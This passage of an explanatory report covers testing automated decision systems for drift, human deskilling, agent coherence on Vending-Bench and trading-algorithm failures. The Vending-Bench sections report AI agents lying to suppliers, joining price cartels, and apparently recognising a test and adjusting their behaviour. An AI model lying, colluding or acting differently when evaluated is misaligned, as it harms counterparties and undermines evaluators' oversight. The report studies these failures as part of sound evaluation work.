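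Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though even in a simple benefits decision some may be worse than others. Suppose the system's 15 errors on the 100 claims were 12 wrong refusals and 3 wrong payments. The caseworker corrected four of the wrong refusals but changed five correct refusals into wrong payments. Together, she and the system made eight errors of each kind, or 16 in total. The system alone was therefore more accurate, but the pair did better if a wrong refusal is more than one and a quarter times as bad as a wrong payment. An office could reasonably keep the caseworker on those grounds, since a wrong refusal may leave someone without rent money.

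Someone can always find another aim to justify a bad override after the fact, so the office should decide which aims its caseworkers may consider, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, before it looks at the results. If caseworkers record which aim led them to override a flag, the office can check whether they apply it consistently and whether claimants benefit.

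## Testing whether a system stays coherent over time

Even a careful randomised trial shows only that caseworkers decided better with the system as it was during the trial. A year later, the office may have a new version of the program, different claimants, newer staff and an amended law. A reviewer who tests for coherence looks for changes like these and finds out whether anyone intended them.

The test's four checks concern the like treatment of like cases, the system's purpose, the approval and recording of changes, and users' understanding.

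A system can pass all four checks and still change a great deal. Change can be a sign that a system is working, as when a fact-checking note on a social platform gains or loses its status because more people have rated it. But if parliament raises the monthly income limit from £1,200 to £1,400, a program that keeps flagging everyone who earns more than £1,200 is now wrong about everyone in between, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The reviewer should therefore compare the system's behaviour with the current rules and facts, not only with what it did last year.

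### The four checks in practice

To check that similar claims are treated alike, the office could keep a few hundred old claims with agreed answers and run them through every new version of the system. The set should include pairs of claims that differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether the claimant applied on paper or online. Experts would have to revise the answers whenever the law changed. Some of these claims should also go to caseworkers, who may decide the same claim differently depending on when they see it.

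A program can give a claimant the same answer every time and still be arbitrary. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects randomness in machine learning with the legal idea of arbitrariness, and uses a measure called self-consistency. Suppose the supplier trains 100 versions of the program, each on a different random sample of the same old claims. Self-consistency is the chance that two versions picked at random agree about a particular claimant. If 95 versions would flag her, it is about 0.90. If only 50 would, it is about 0.50, and her refusal depends on which version the supplier happened to install. For claims like hers, the program could make no recommendation and leave the decision to the caseworker.

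The purpose can change without any change to the software. Suppose the office bought the program to find claims that need a closer look, and a new manager then sets a target of 200 refusals a week. The flags stay the same, but caseworkers now use them to fill a quota. A technical test would miss this, so the reviewer has to compare the reasons the office recorded when it bought the program with how people use it now.

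The third check, on approvals and records, partly involves deciding who is in charge. Drawing on a three-day meeting of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call for research on who should monitor AI agents for drift, who may suspend or revoke their approval, and what evidence would justify approving them again. An office with a simple flagging program needs to answer the same questions. Badly controlled software changes harmed the trading firms Knight Capital and Two Sigma, and revising an AI agent's instructions carries similar risks. Even a complete set of approvals may be misleading because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, documentation is often not updated when the software changes.

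A reviewer could check whether caseworkers still understand the program by asking them to predict which of 20 claims it will flag and which it is likely to get wrong. If their predictions get worse after an update, the office has a problem even if the program has improved.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift in inputs means that the cases themselves change. If a large factory closes, the office may receive many more claims from people with irregular earnings, whose claims the program has always handled badly. The program may then make more mistakes overall, even if it is as accurate as before for each kind of claimant.

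The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same facts call for a different answer than before. Researchers call this concept drift. For example, a claimant who earns £1,300 was over the old income limit but qualifies under the new one. Less obviously, if employers start paying people through a new kind of contract, a payslip that once indicated steady work may no longer do so.

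An office can often detect drift in inputs by looking at the claims alone. Concept drift is harder to detect, because somebody has to know the right answers. Appeals provide some of them, but six months late and only for people who appeal, so the office also needs experts to judge a random sample of recent claims. The sample has to be fairly large. If the share of wrong flags doubles from 5% to 10%, the average number of errors in a sample of 50 flags rises from two or three to five, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a sample of 400 flags, the average rises from 20 to 40, and chance is much less likely to produce a difference that large.

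### The population stability index

Lenders have long used a simple measure of drift called the population stability index. The analyst sorts cases into groups, such as bands of income or of risk score, and compares the share of cases in each group now with the share at some earlier time:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. A group whose share has grown gives two positive factors, and a group whose share has shrunk gives two negative ones, so every change adds to the total.

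Suppose the program used to flag 20% of claims and now flags 40%. The flagged group contributes 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20), or about 0.14. The unflagged group fell from 80% to 60% and contributes −0.20 × ln(0.60/0.80), or about 0.06. The index is therefore about 0.20.

Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher as major change. Some use 0.2 as the upper threshold, and this office's index is right at that value. The thresholds are rules of thumb and do not depend on the number of cases. If an analyst sorts 100 claims from each of two months into ten equally common groups, chance alone will produce an index of about 0.18 on average. With 1,000 claims a month, the figure is about 0.02.

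The index also leaves out most of what a reviewer wants to know. Its value would be the same if the flagged share had fallen from 40% to 20%. It would be zero if the program still flagged 20% of claims but had switched from flagging people with high incomes to flagging people who apply on paper. A value of 0.20 could result from a factory closure, a new version of the program, duplicated payslips in the tax register or a change in the law, and flagging more claims would be correct in only some of these cases.

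Running the current version on last year's claims helps narrow down the cause. If it flags 40% of those too, the program has changed. If it flags only 20%, the claimants or their data have changed. Experts must still read some of the newly flagged claims to check whether the flags are right.

### Updates that users cannot predict

An update that makes a program more accurate can make its users less accurate, because it may fail on cases where they have learned to trust it. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring this as compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the office tests both versions on the same 1,000 claims:

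| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version gets 930 claims right, up from 900, but it fails on 50 claims that the old version got right, so its compatibility is 850/900, or about 0.94.

Suppose ideal caseworkers knew exactly which kinds of claim the old version gets wrong. They would decide those 100 claims themselves, always correctly, and accept the program's answer on the rest, so the office would get all 1,000 right. If they kept working the same way after the update, they would accept 50 wrong answers. The office's accuracy would fall to 95%, even though the program's had risen from 90% to 93%. Real caseworkers know much less about a program's weaknesses, so the loss would probably be smaller.

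*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper, tested the idea with people who made 150 decisions with advice from an AI system. Halfway through, an 85% accurate system replaced the original, which was 80% accurate. Updates that kept the old pattern of errors improved the joint results, but updates that introduced new errors made them worse. Performance dropped after the switch and then levelled off as people adjusted, so at least part of the harm seems to come from having to relearn the system's errors. Staff in an office that updates its program every month may never have time to relearn them.

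Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old one did not make. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes a way to improve this trade-off by adjusting the penalty to each user, though in one test the benefit ranged from about 4% to 60% across six groups of users. An easier measure is to look at the 50 claims that now fail and tell caseworkers what those claims have in common. The office should do this anyway, because the compatibility score of 0.94 would be the same whether the 50 errors were minor or left families without rent money.

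With language models, an update can also change how a system behaves while it pursues a goal. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has each model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. However, Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, and it earned less than Opus 5 when it ran a business alone.

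Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This makes the examples fairly convincing, but the comparison between versions is rough because Opus 5.5 played only four competitive games and whether an agent joins a cartel may depend on its rivals. Still, a firm that chose its next model by earnings alone would have missed both changes in conduct.

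### Systems that change their own data

A system can also cause drift itself. The benefits office checks flagged claims closely, so it finds more errors in them than in claims it barely reads. If the supplier trains the next version on those records, the program may learn to flag the same kinds of people even more often. Claimants also respond to the system, and if they hear that paper claims tend to be flagged, they will apply online.

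Perdomo and colleagues studied this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A model is performatively stable if, after people have used it and it has affected the data, retraining on the new data would give the same model again. If θ stands for a model's settings, a stable model θₛ satisfies

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θₛ).

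Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how wrong a model is about a case, and E is the average over cases. D(θₛ) is the range of cases that arises when people use θₛ, and "arg min" means the settings with the smallest average loss. So no other model would do better than θₛ on the data that θₛ has helped to produce.

Suppose the program estimates what share of claims from people with irregular earnings contain an error. If the estimate were zero, the office would check these claims only lightly and record errors in 10% of them. For each percentage point added to the estimate, the office checks more closely and finds errors in another 0.5% of claims. With an estimate of 10%, it therefore records errors in 15% of claims. The supplier retrains the program, the estimate rises to 15%, and the office then records errors in 17.5%. The figures settle at 20%, where the estimate matches the recorded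 share.

That estimate is stable, but the claimants have not changed since it was 10%. Anyone who measured only how well the program predicts the records would see it improve with each retraining. To learn how often different groups really make errors, the office would need to check a random sample of claims equally closely, whatever the program estimated.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, mainly that the loss has a suitable curved shape with a single lowest point and that small changes in the model do not change the data too much. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the example, if each point in the estimate added 1.2 points to the recorded share instead of half a point, the estimate would rise from 10% to 22%, then to 36%, and keep rising until the program predicted an error in every claim.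 *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one method that makes retraining steadier by preventing large jumps between versions and another that does so by combining the results of several earlier rounds.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the model with the lowest loss in use. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and what the office records for each claim, counting an error as 1 and no error as 0. At the stable estimate of 20%, the average loss is 0.16. If the program always estimated zero, the office would record errors in only 10% of claims and the average loss would be 0.10. The loss is lower because the office has almost stopped looking for errors, which it does not want. Even if a model is stable or has a low loss, testers still need to check whether it serves its purpose.

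### Loss of human skill

The people using a system also change, even if the software and the cases stay the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who have been using AI become worse at finding growths in the bowel without it. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

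Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

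However, the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. After the software arrived, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it, but nobody could randomly assign patients to come before or after its introduction. The centres also carried out 734 examinations with AI in the later period as well as the 648 without it, almost three-quarters more in total than in the earlier period. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths even if they have lost no skill.

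The results with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors who used the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they achieved before they had it. They may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, but it seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the workload hindered the doctors. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then compare how both groups perform without it.

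Loss of skill would also distort the decision-support test. The caseworker in the earlier example got 75 claims in 100 right alone and 84 with the system. If years of relying on flags reduced her unaided score to 70 while the joint score stayed at 84, the system's apparent benefit would grow from 9 points to 14. The supplier could present this as an improvement, although the decisions claimants received would be no more accurate. An office should therefore keep the original baseline as well as measuring a new one.

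The office could measure a new baseline by hiding the flags on a small random sample of claims each week. This would also give caseworkers some practice at deciding without the flags. The pilots of Air France flight 447 lacked this kind of practice when their autopilot disconnected and they had to fly manually. Claimants in the sample might get worse decisions, so a second caseworker should probably review each one.

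### AI agents over a simulated year

An AI agent may take thousands of steps towards a single goal, so it can lose coherence within one task, without any update or new data. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests for this with a task that is hard because it is long, although each step is easy. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders and stocks goods, sets prices, and pays a $2 daily fee.

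Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model on the test, averaged $2,218 in cash and goods at the end of its five runs. The one person who tried the task made $844 in a five-hour session. But the model's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. All the models had runs that went badly wrong, usually because they misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant actions from which they rarely recovered.

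In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived when it had not, and so failed to stock the machine. It then wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales, and announced that it was closing. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. A small factual mistake led to a series of actions that each made some sense if the previous ones were right. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not prevent them.

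Newer models do much better on a harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average, though no person seems to have achieved this.

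The bank balance is an imperfect measure of coherence. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, which is a sign of coherence, and also find goods at low prices, which mainly takes commercial skill. An agent could follow one sensible plan all year and still make little money because it haggles badly.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had each agent manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with customer demand based on real sales records. They compared five models with a simple program that follows fixed stock-control rules. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs.

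Results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both varied between runs by around 11% of their averages, but GPT-6.1 Sol finished with three times as much on average, 309,000 yuan compared with 103,000. Consistent results therefore do not show that an agent performs well. Kimi K3's results varied much more, by 46% of its average, so a single run could have given a very misleading impression of it.

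Shi and colleagues also compared an early month with a late one. Daily growth in assets fell in 13 of the 15 runs, even though several agents had improved at tasks such as pricing or avoiding waste. One agent increased its gross profit but spent most of the gain on storage and visits to the machines. Changes in the weather, holidays and stock may explain part of the decline, so the comparison does not prove that the agents got worse at making decisions.

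The records of individual runs show more directly how agents lose track. One agent placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. One of those products had not sold at all in that time, and the agent ordered 80 more units although it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Another agent tried to send out more stock than it had, corrected the mistake, and made the same mistake five days later. It could evidently respond to an error message but did not change the plan that had caused the error. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common such failures are.

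An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. During the simulated year, the model recalled details from the published paper about the test and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were there to test it. It was partly right, since the designers had included both on purpose. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, though it is unclear whether its suspicions were the reason.

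AI agents have also failed at running real businesses. Futurism describes one that was given $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A benefits office that uses an agent would do well to mix its reference claims in with ordinary ones, in the same format and at the same times of day, so that the agent cannot easily tell which claims are tests.

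## Trading algorithms

Financial regulators sometimes publish minute-by-minute accounts of how an automated system failed. These accounts make it possible to apply the tests of accountability, decision support and coherence to real firms, in a business where software makes most decisions without human approval.

### What the software decides

A trading algorithm is a program that decides some or all of the details of an order to buy or sell. Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses the European definition in its *Final Notice* (2024) against Citigroup's London broker. Under that definition, a computer determines matters such as whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards, with little or no human intervention.

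Some algorithms only carry out a decision a person has already made. A fund that wants to sell a million shares in a day may use a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which divides the order into small pieces according to how many shares usually trade in each hour. Other algorithms predict prices and choose what to buy. Market makers use algorithms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, profiting from the gap between the two prices.

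People delegate trading decisions to algorithms mainly for speed. When software at the broker Knight Capital malfunctioned in 2012, it completed 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Nobody could have approved them one at a time. People therefore use their judgement before trading starts, when they design and test the algorithm and set limits such as a maximum order size, and again if they have to stop it.

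### Rules that assign the work

Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, a firm remains responsible for its algorithms even when another company runs its computers. The firm must have clear governance, limits on the price and size of orders, and staff who monitor trading as it happens. Its compliance officers need at least a general understanding of the algorithms and contact with someone who can cancel every outstanding order.

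The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed technical standards. Britain kept these rules after it left the EU. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must then introduce it under tight limits, such as a cap on the number of securities it trades. Any material change requires a new review. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel its unexecuted orders.

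Once a year, the firm assesses its own algorithms and controls, tests them under stress and writes a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct any faults found. The report matters for tracing because developers, traders and compliance officers each know only part of what an algorithm can do. It should combine their knowledge, but a manager could still approve it without understanding it.

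The kill function cancels unfilled orders, but it does not undo trades the firm has already made. Somebody also has to realise that it is time to use it.

Separate European rules on order records help an investigator work backwards from a trade. For each trade, a firm must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. Each algorithm needs its own identifier, which the firm must use consistently. An investigator who finds an algorithm's identifier still has to find out who approved that algorithm, so these records are useful only together with the approvals that RTS 6 requires.

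The United States places more responsibility on one person, the broker's chief executive, who must certify every year that the firm's controls comply with the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this rule in 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) against Knight explains that the rule also applies when customers direct their own trading through the broker. Annual certification is a strong form of role responsibility, though the chief executive relies on what other people say about the software.

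India has extended similar duties to algorithms used by ordinary investors. In *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), SEBI, the country's securities regulator, requires orders from these algorithms to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. According to Taxmann's *SEBI Proposes a Framework to Facilitate Safer Participation of Retail Investors* (2025), a broker also needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers. TaxGuru (2025) reports that the scheme distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see, from "black box" ones, which carry extra requirements such as registration as a research analyst. The scheme was due to start in August 2025, but brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time. SEBI moved the date to October and then extended it again (SEBI, 2025).

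A tag lets the exchange identify the algorithm that sent an order and the broker responsible for it. An investor could easily mistake the exchange's permission for a recommendation, although the tag does not indicate whether the algorithm is any good.

### What the programmer knew

These rules can lead an investigator to a programmer, but they do not settle what the programmer must have known to lose a legal case. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's software left the exchange with very few orders. B2C2's algorithm then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set an extreme price for when there were too few orders to calculate a normal one. Quoine reversed the trades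 the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract may fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. But two computer programs made the contracts, and a program doesn't know anything in the sense the doctrine requires, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority did so because an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer has set it to do.

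The resulting test is hard to meet. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the programmer must have known, or be treated in law as having known, that only a mistaken party would accept the algorithm's offer, and must have acted to take advantage of this. The court considered the whole period from when the program was written to when the contract was made, whereas a lower court had considered only the time of writing. The longer period covers a programmer who discovers after writing the algorithm that it profits from other people's errors and leaves it running.

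B2C2 won, with the majority finding that its programmer had no such knowledge. Asia Law Network adds that the mistake was in any case about how the platform worked, and that Quoine's side was responsible for setting limits to stop trades at such rates. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. At 250 times the market rate, such a trader would fairly obviously have thought they were a mistake.

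The case decided who could keep the money, a narrower question than who was to blame. It also concerned a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whether the approach can work for non-deterministic AI systems that make each decision without human involvement.

However, determinism may be the wrong criterion. A neural network that has stopped learning can be deterministic, yet its programmer may have no idea what it will offer. The court's reasoning works when a programmer can roughly predict what the program will do in a given situation. When nobody can, courts applying the test will tend to find that the programmer knew nothing, and the party that used the algorithm will usually win. This would give firms a reason to remain ignorant, unless courts also ask what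 the firms should have found out by testing.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Trading systems also advise people, often through alerts prompting them to reconsider an order. Citigroup's experience on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, is a discouraging example. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had separate boxes for the value of the shares and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell shares worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

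The trader checked the order. One field normally showed the order's value, but its price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking supervisor, reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list. It contained no figure, only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft blocks.

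The next pop-up was a short table with the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" on that too, so the design of the earlier list may not fully explain the error. Perhaps the earlier check had convinced the trader that the order was right, and the pop-ups seemed like a formality. The intended order was too small to trigger the limits on value, which were $50 million for one company's shares and $100 million for the whole order. A long list of warnings about size should therefore have surprised the trader, unless traders were used to clicking through such lists.

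The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 orders, one for each company's shares:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| They began to trade, then the system suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
| They could continue until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

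Automatic controls therefore dealt with most of the error, and the VWAP algorithm limited the damage further by spreading the sales over the day. The people monitoring trading did much less. The team that monitored Citigroup's own trading was on leave and had handed over to a desk that normally handled clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. As European markets fell, its staff telephoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

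The trader found the mistake by accident. At 9:07 they opened a different system to see whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million and growing. This was a good defeater because it contradicted a definite expectation, whereas the 711 warnings gave the trader nothing specific to compare with the order. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, about 24 times the amount intended, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

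A hard block on the total value would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but nobody had introduced it in London. A block will sometimes stop a large order that somebody wants to place, but this is a minor problem if a senior colleague can approve the order by another route. When a mistake could be this expensive and legitimate orders of the same size are rare, a firm should prefer a block to a warning.

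One incident cannot show that alerts never help, because penalty notices don't cover the errors that traders caught. A firm could measure how well alerts work by planting mistakes in a simulated order system and counting how often traders cancel bad orders after a warning, and how often they cancel good ones. Researchers measure reliance on advice with a similar pair of rates. The simulation would have to include the whole chain of systems. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them, so it had little chance of discovering how a missing price in one system would affect a warning in another.

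The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. Their notices describe the trader's error as the immediate cause, but their findings concern the firm's controls, so the trader did not become a moral crumple zone. The PRA records that it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, the firm lost $2.7 million after staff sent half of a large purchase to an exchange without the matching sale. The firm's monitoring system did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size. Citigroup had therefore known for four years that its staff could miss an important alert among many.

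The firm had also let one control go out of date. The trading system suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The change was reasonable at the time, but two years later it meant the system suspended fewer of the mistaken orders.

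### Knight Capital's eighth server

Outdated software did far more damage at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. In its order, the SEC traced the failure back nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

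In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was filled, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

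In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote new code and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to replace the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would switch on only the new code. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight did not require anyone to do so.

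The programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not have. It lost more than $460 million.

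Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the trouble started, technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

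The router failed three of the four checks for coherence. It did not treat like cases alike, because the result of an order depended on which server received it. The record of changes was wrong, because Knight mistakenly believed it had updated all eight servers. The technicians' understanding of the system was also out of date, so their repair made things worse. The router passed the fourth check because its purpose had stayed the same. Knight could have found the fault by sending one test order through each server and comparing the results. The SEC thought a simple written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the loss.

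Knight also had no good way to stop the faulty trading. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to the router. A monitoring screen showed senior staff the growing position but not the limit, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading.

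Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate that the market access rule requires, after eight senior employees had signed certificates of their own. The SEC found the chief executive's certificate defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply, though the SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Correct wording would not have saved the firm. The reviews behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the chief executive could have certified in good faith that the controls complied and still been wrong.

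Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate prices in the live market. The firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems might also send bad orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

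A researcher at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, allegedly changed its models in secret, whereas Knight's managers had authorised the change that went wrong there. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that the researcher, Jian Wu, manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma used these models to predict the performance of securities and to make investment decisions for clients. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges, accusing Wu of making the models appear more profitable than they were so that he would earn more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025).

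Two Sigma had settled its own case with the SEC in January 2025. The SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that too many people could alter the models' settings, but that the firm did not address the weakness until August 2023. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. Changes to the settings had made some clients' funds do better and others worse, and the firm repaid about $165 million to those that did worse.

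Reviewers can detect unauthorised changes by checking daily that the settings a model is using match the last approved settings. It would be better still to prevent researchers from changing a live model by themselves. A reviewer who judged the models by profit might not have noticed anything wrong, and might even have praised the funds that gained. Reading the approval records would not have revealed the problem either, because an unauthorised change leaves no approval record.

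The case leaves no responsibility gap, even though a machine made the trades. If the allegations are true, Wu is responsible for the changes. The firm is responsible for leaving the weakness in place for more than four years after its staff pointed it out.

### What British regulators found in 2025

Citigroup, Knight and Two Sigma came to public attention because something had gone wrong. The British regulator, the FCA, has also reviewed firms that had not necessarily had an incident. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well a sample of firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. Kirui's *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that the sample contained ten firms, and that governance and oversight had improved since the previous review in 2018. Larger firms tended to submit fuller self-assessments,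 while smaller ones often left gaps.

MLex's *UK trading firms told to improve compliance with algorithmic control frameworks* (2025) notes that compliance varied significantly even after the FCA took account of each firm's size and complexity. *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, by the law firm Reed Smith, lists the main weaknesses. Some documents were incomplete or out of date, and it was not always clear who was in charge of a control. Compliance staff varied in their technical knowledge, testing records were inconsistent, and some firms had too few resources to watch for market abuse.

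Several of these faults resemble those in the earlier cases. Knight's description of its controls was incomplete for a year, and a control without an owner can easily stay at 15% for two years. Ten firms are too few to show how common the problems are. A firm with untidy documents may still trade safely, but it will struggle to explain itself to a forum after an accident.

The FCA gave firms individual feedback and sometimes asked for an attestation, a formal statement that the firm would make the necessary improvements. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that it did so with two firms. An attestation gives the regulator someone to question later, but Knight's certificate shows that the regulator should also ask what that person did to check whether the statement was true.

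### Collusion that nobody intended

In all these cases, an investigator could point to something a person had done or failed to do. Learning algorithms could cause harm that is harder to trace, by settling on high prices without anyone instructing them to.

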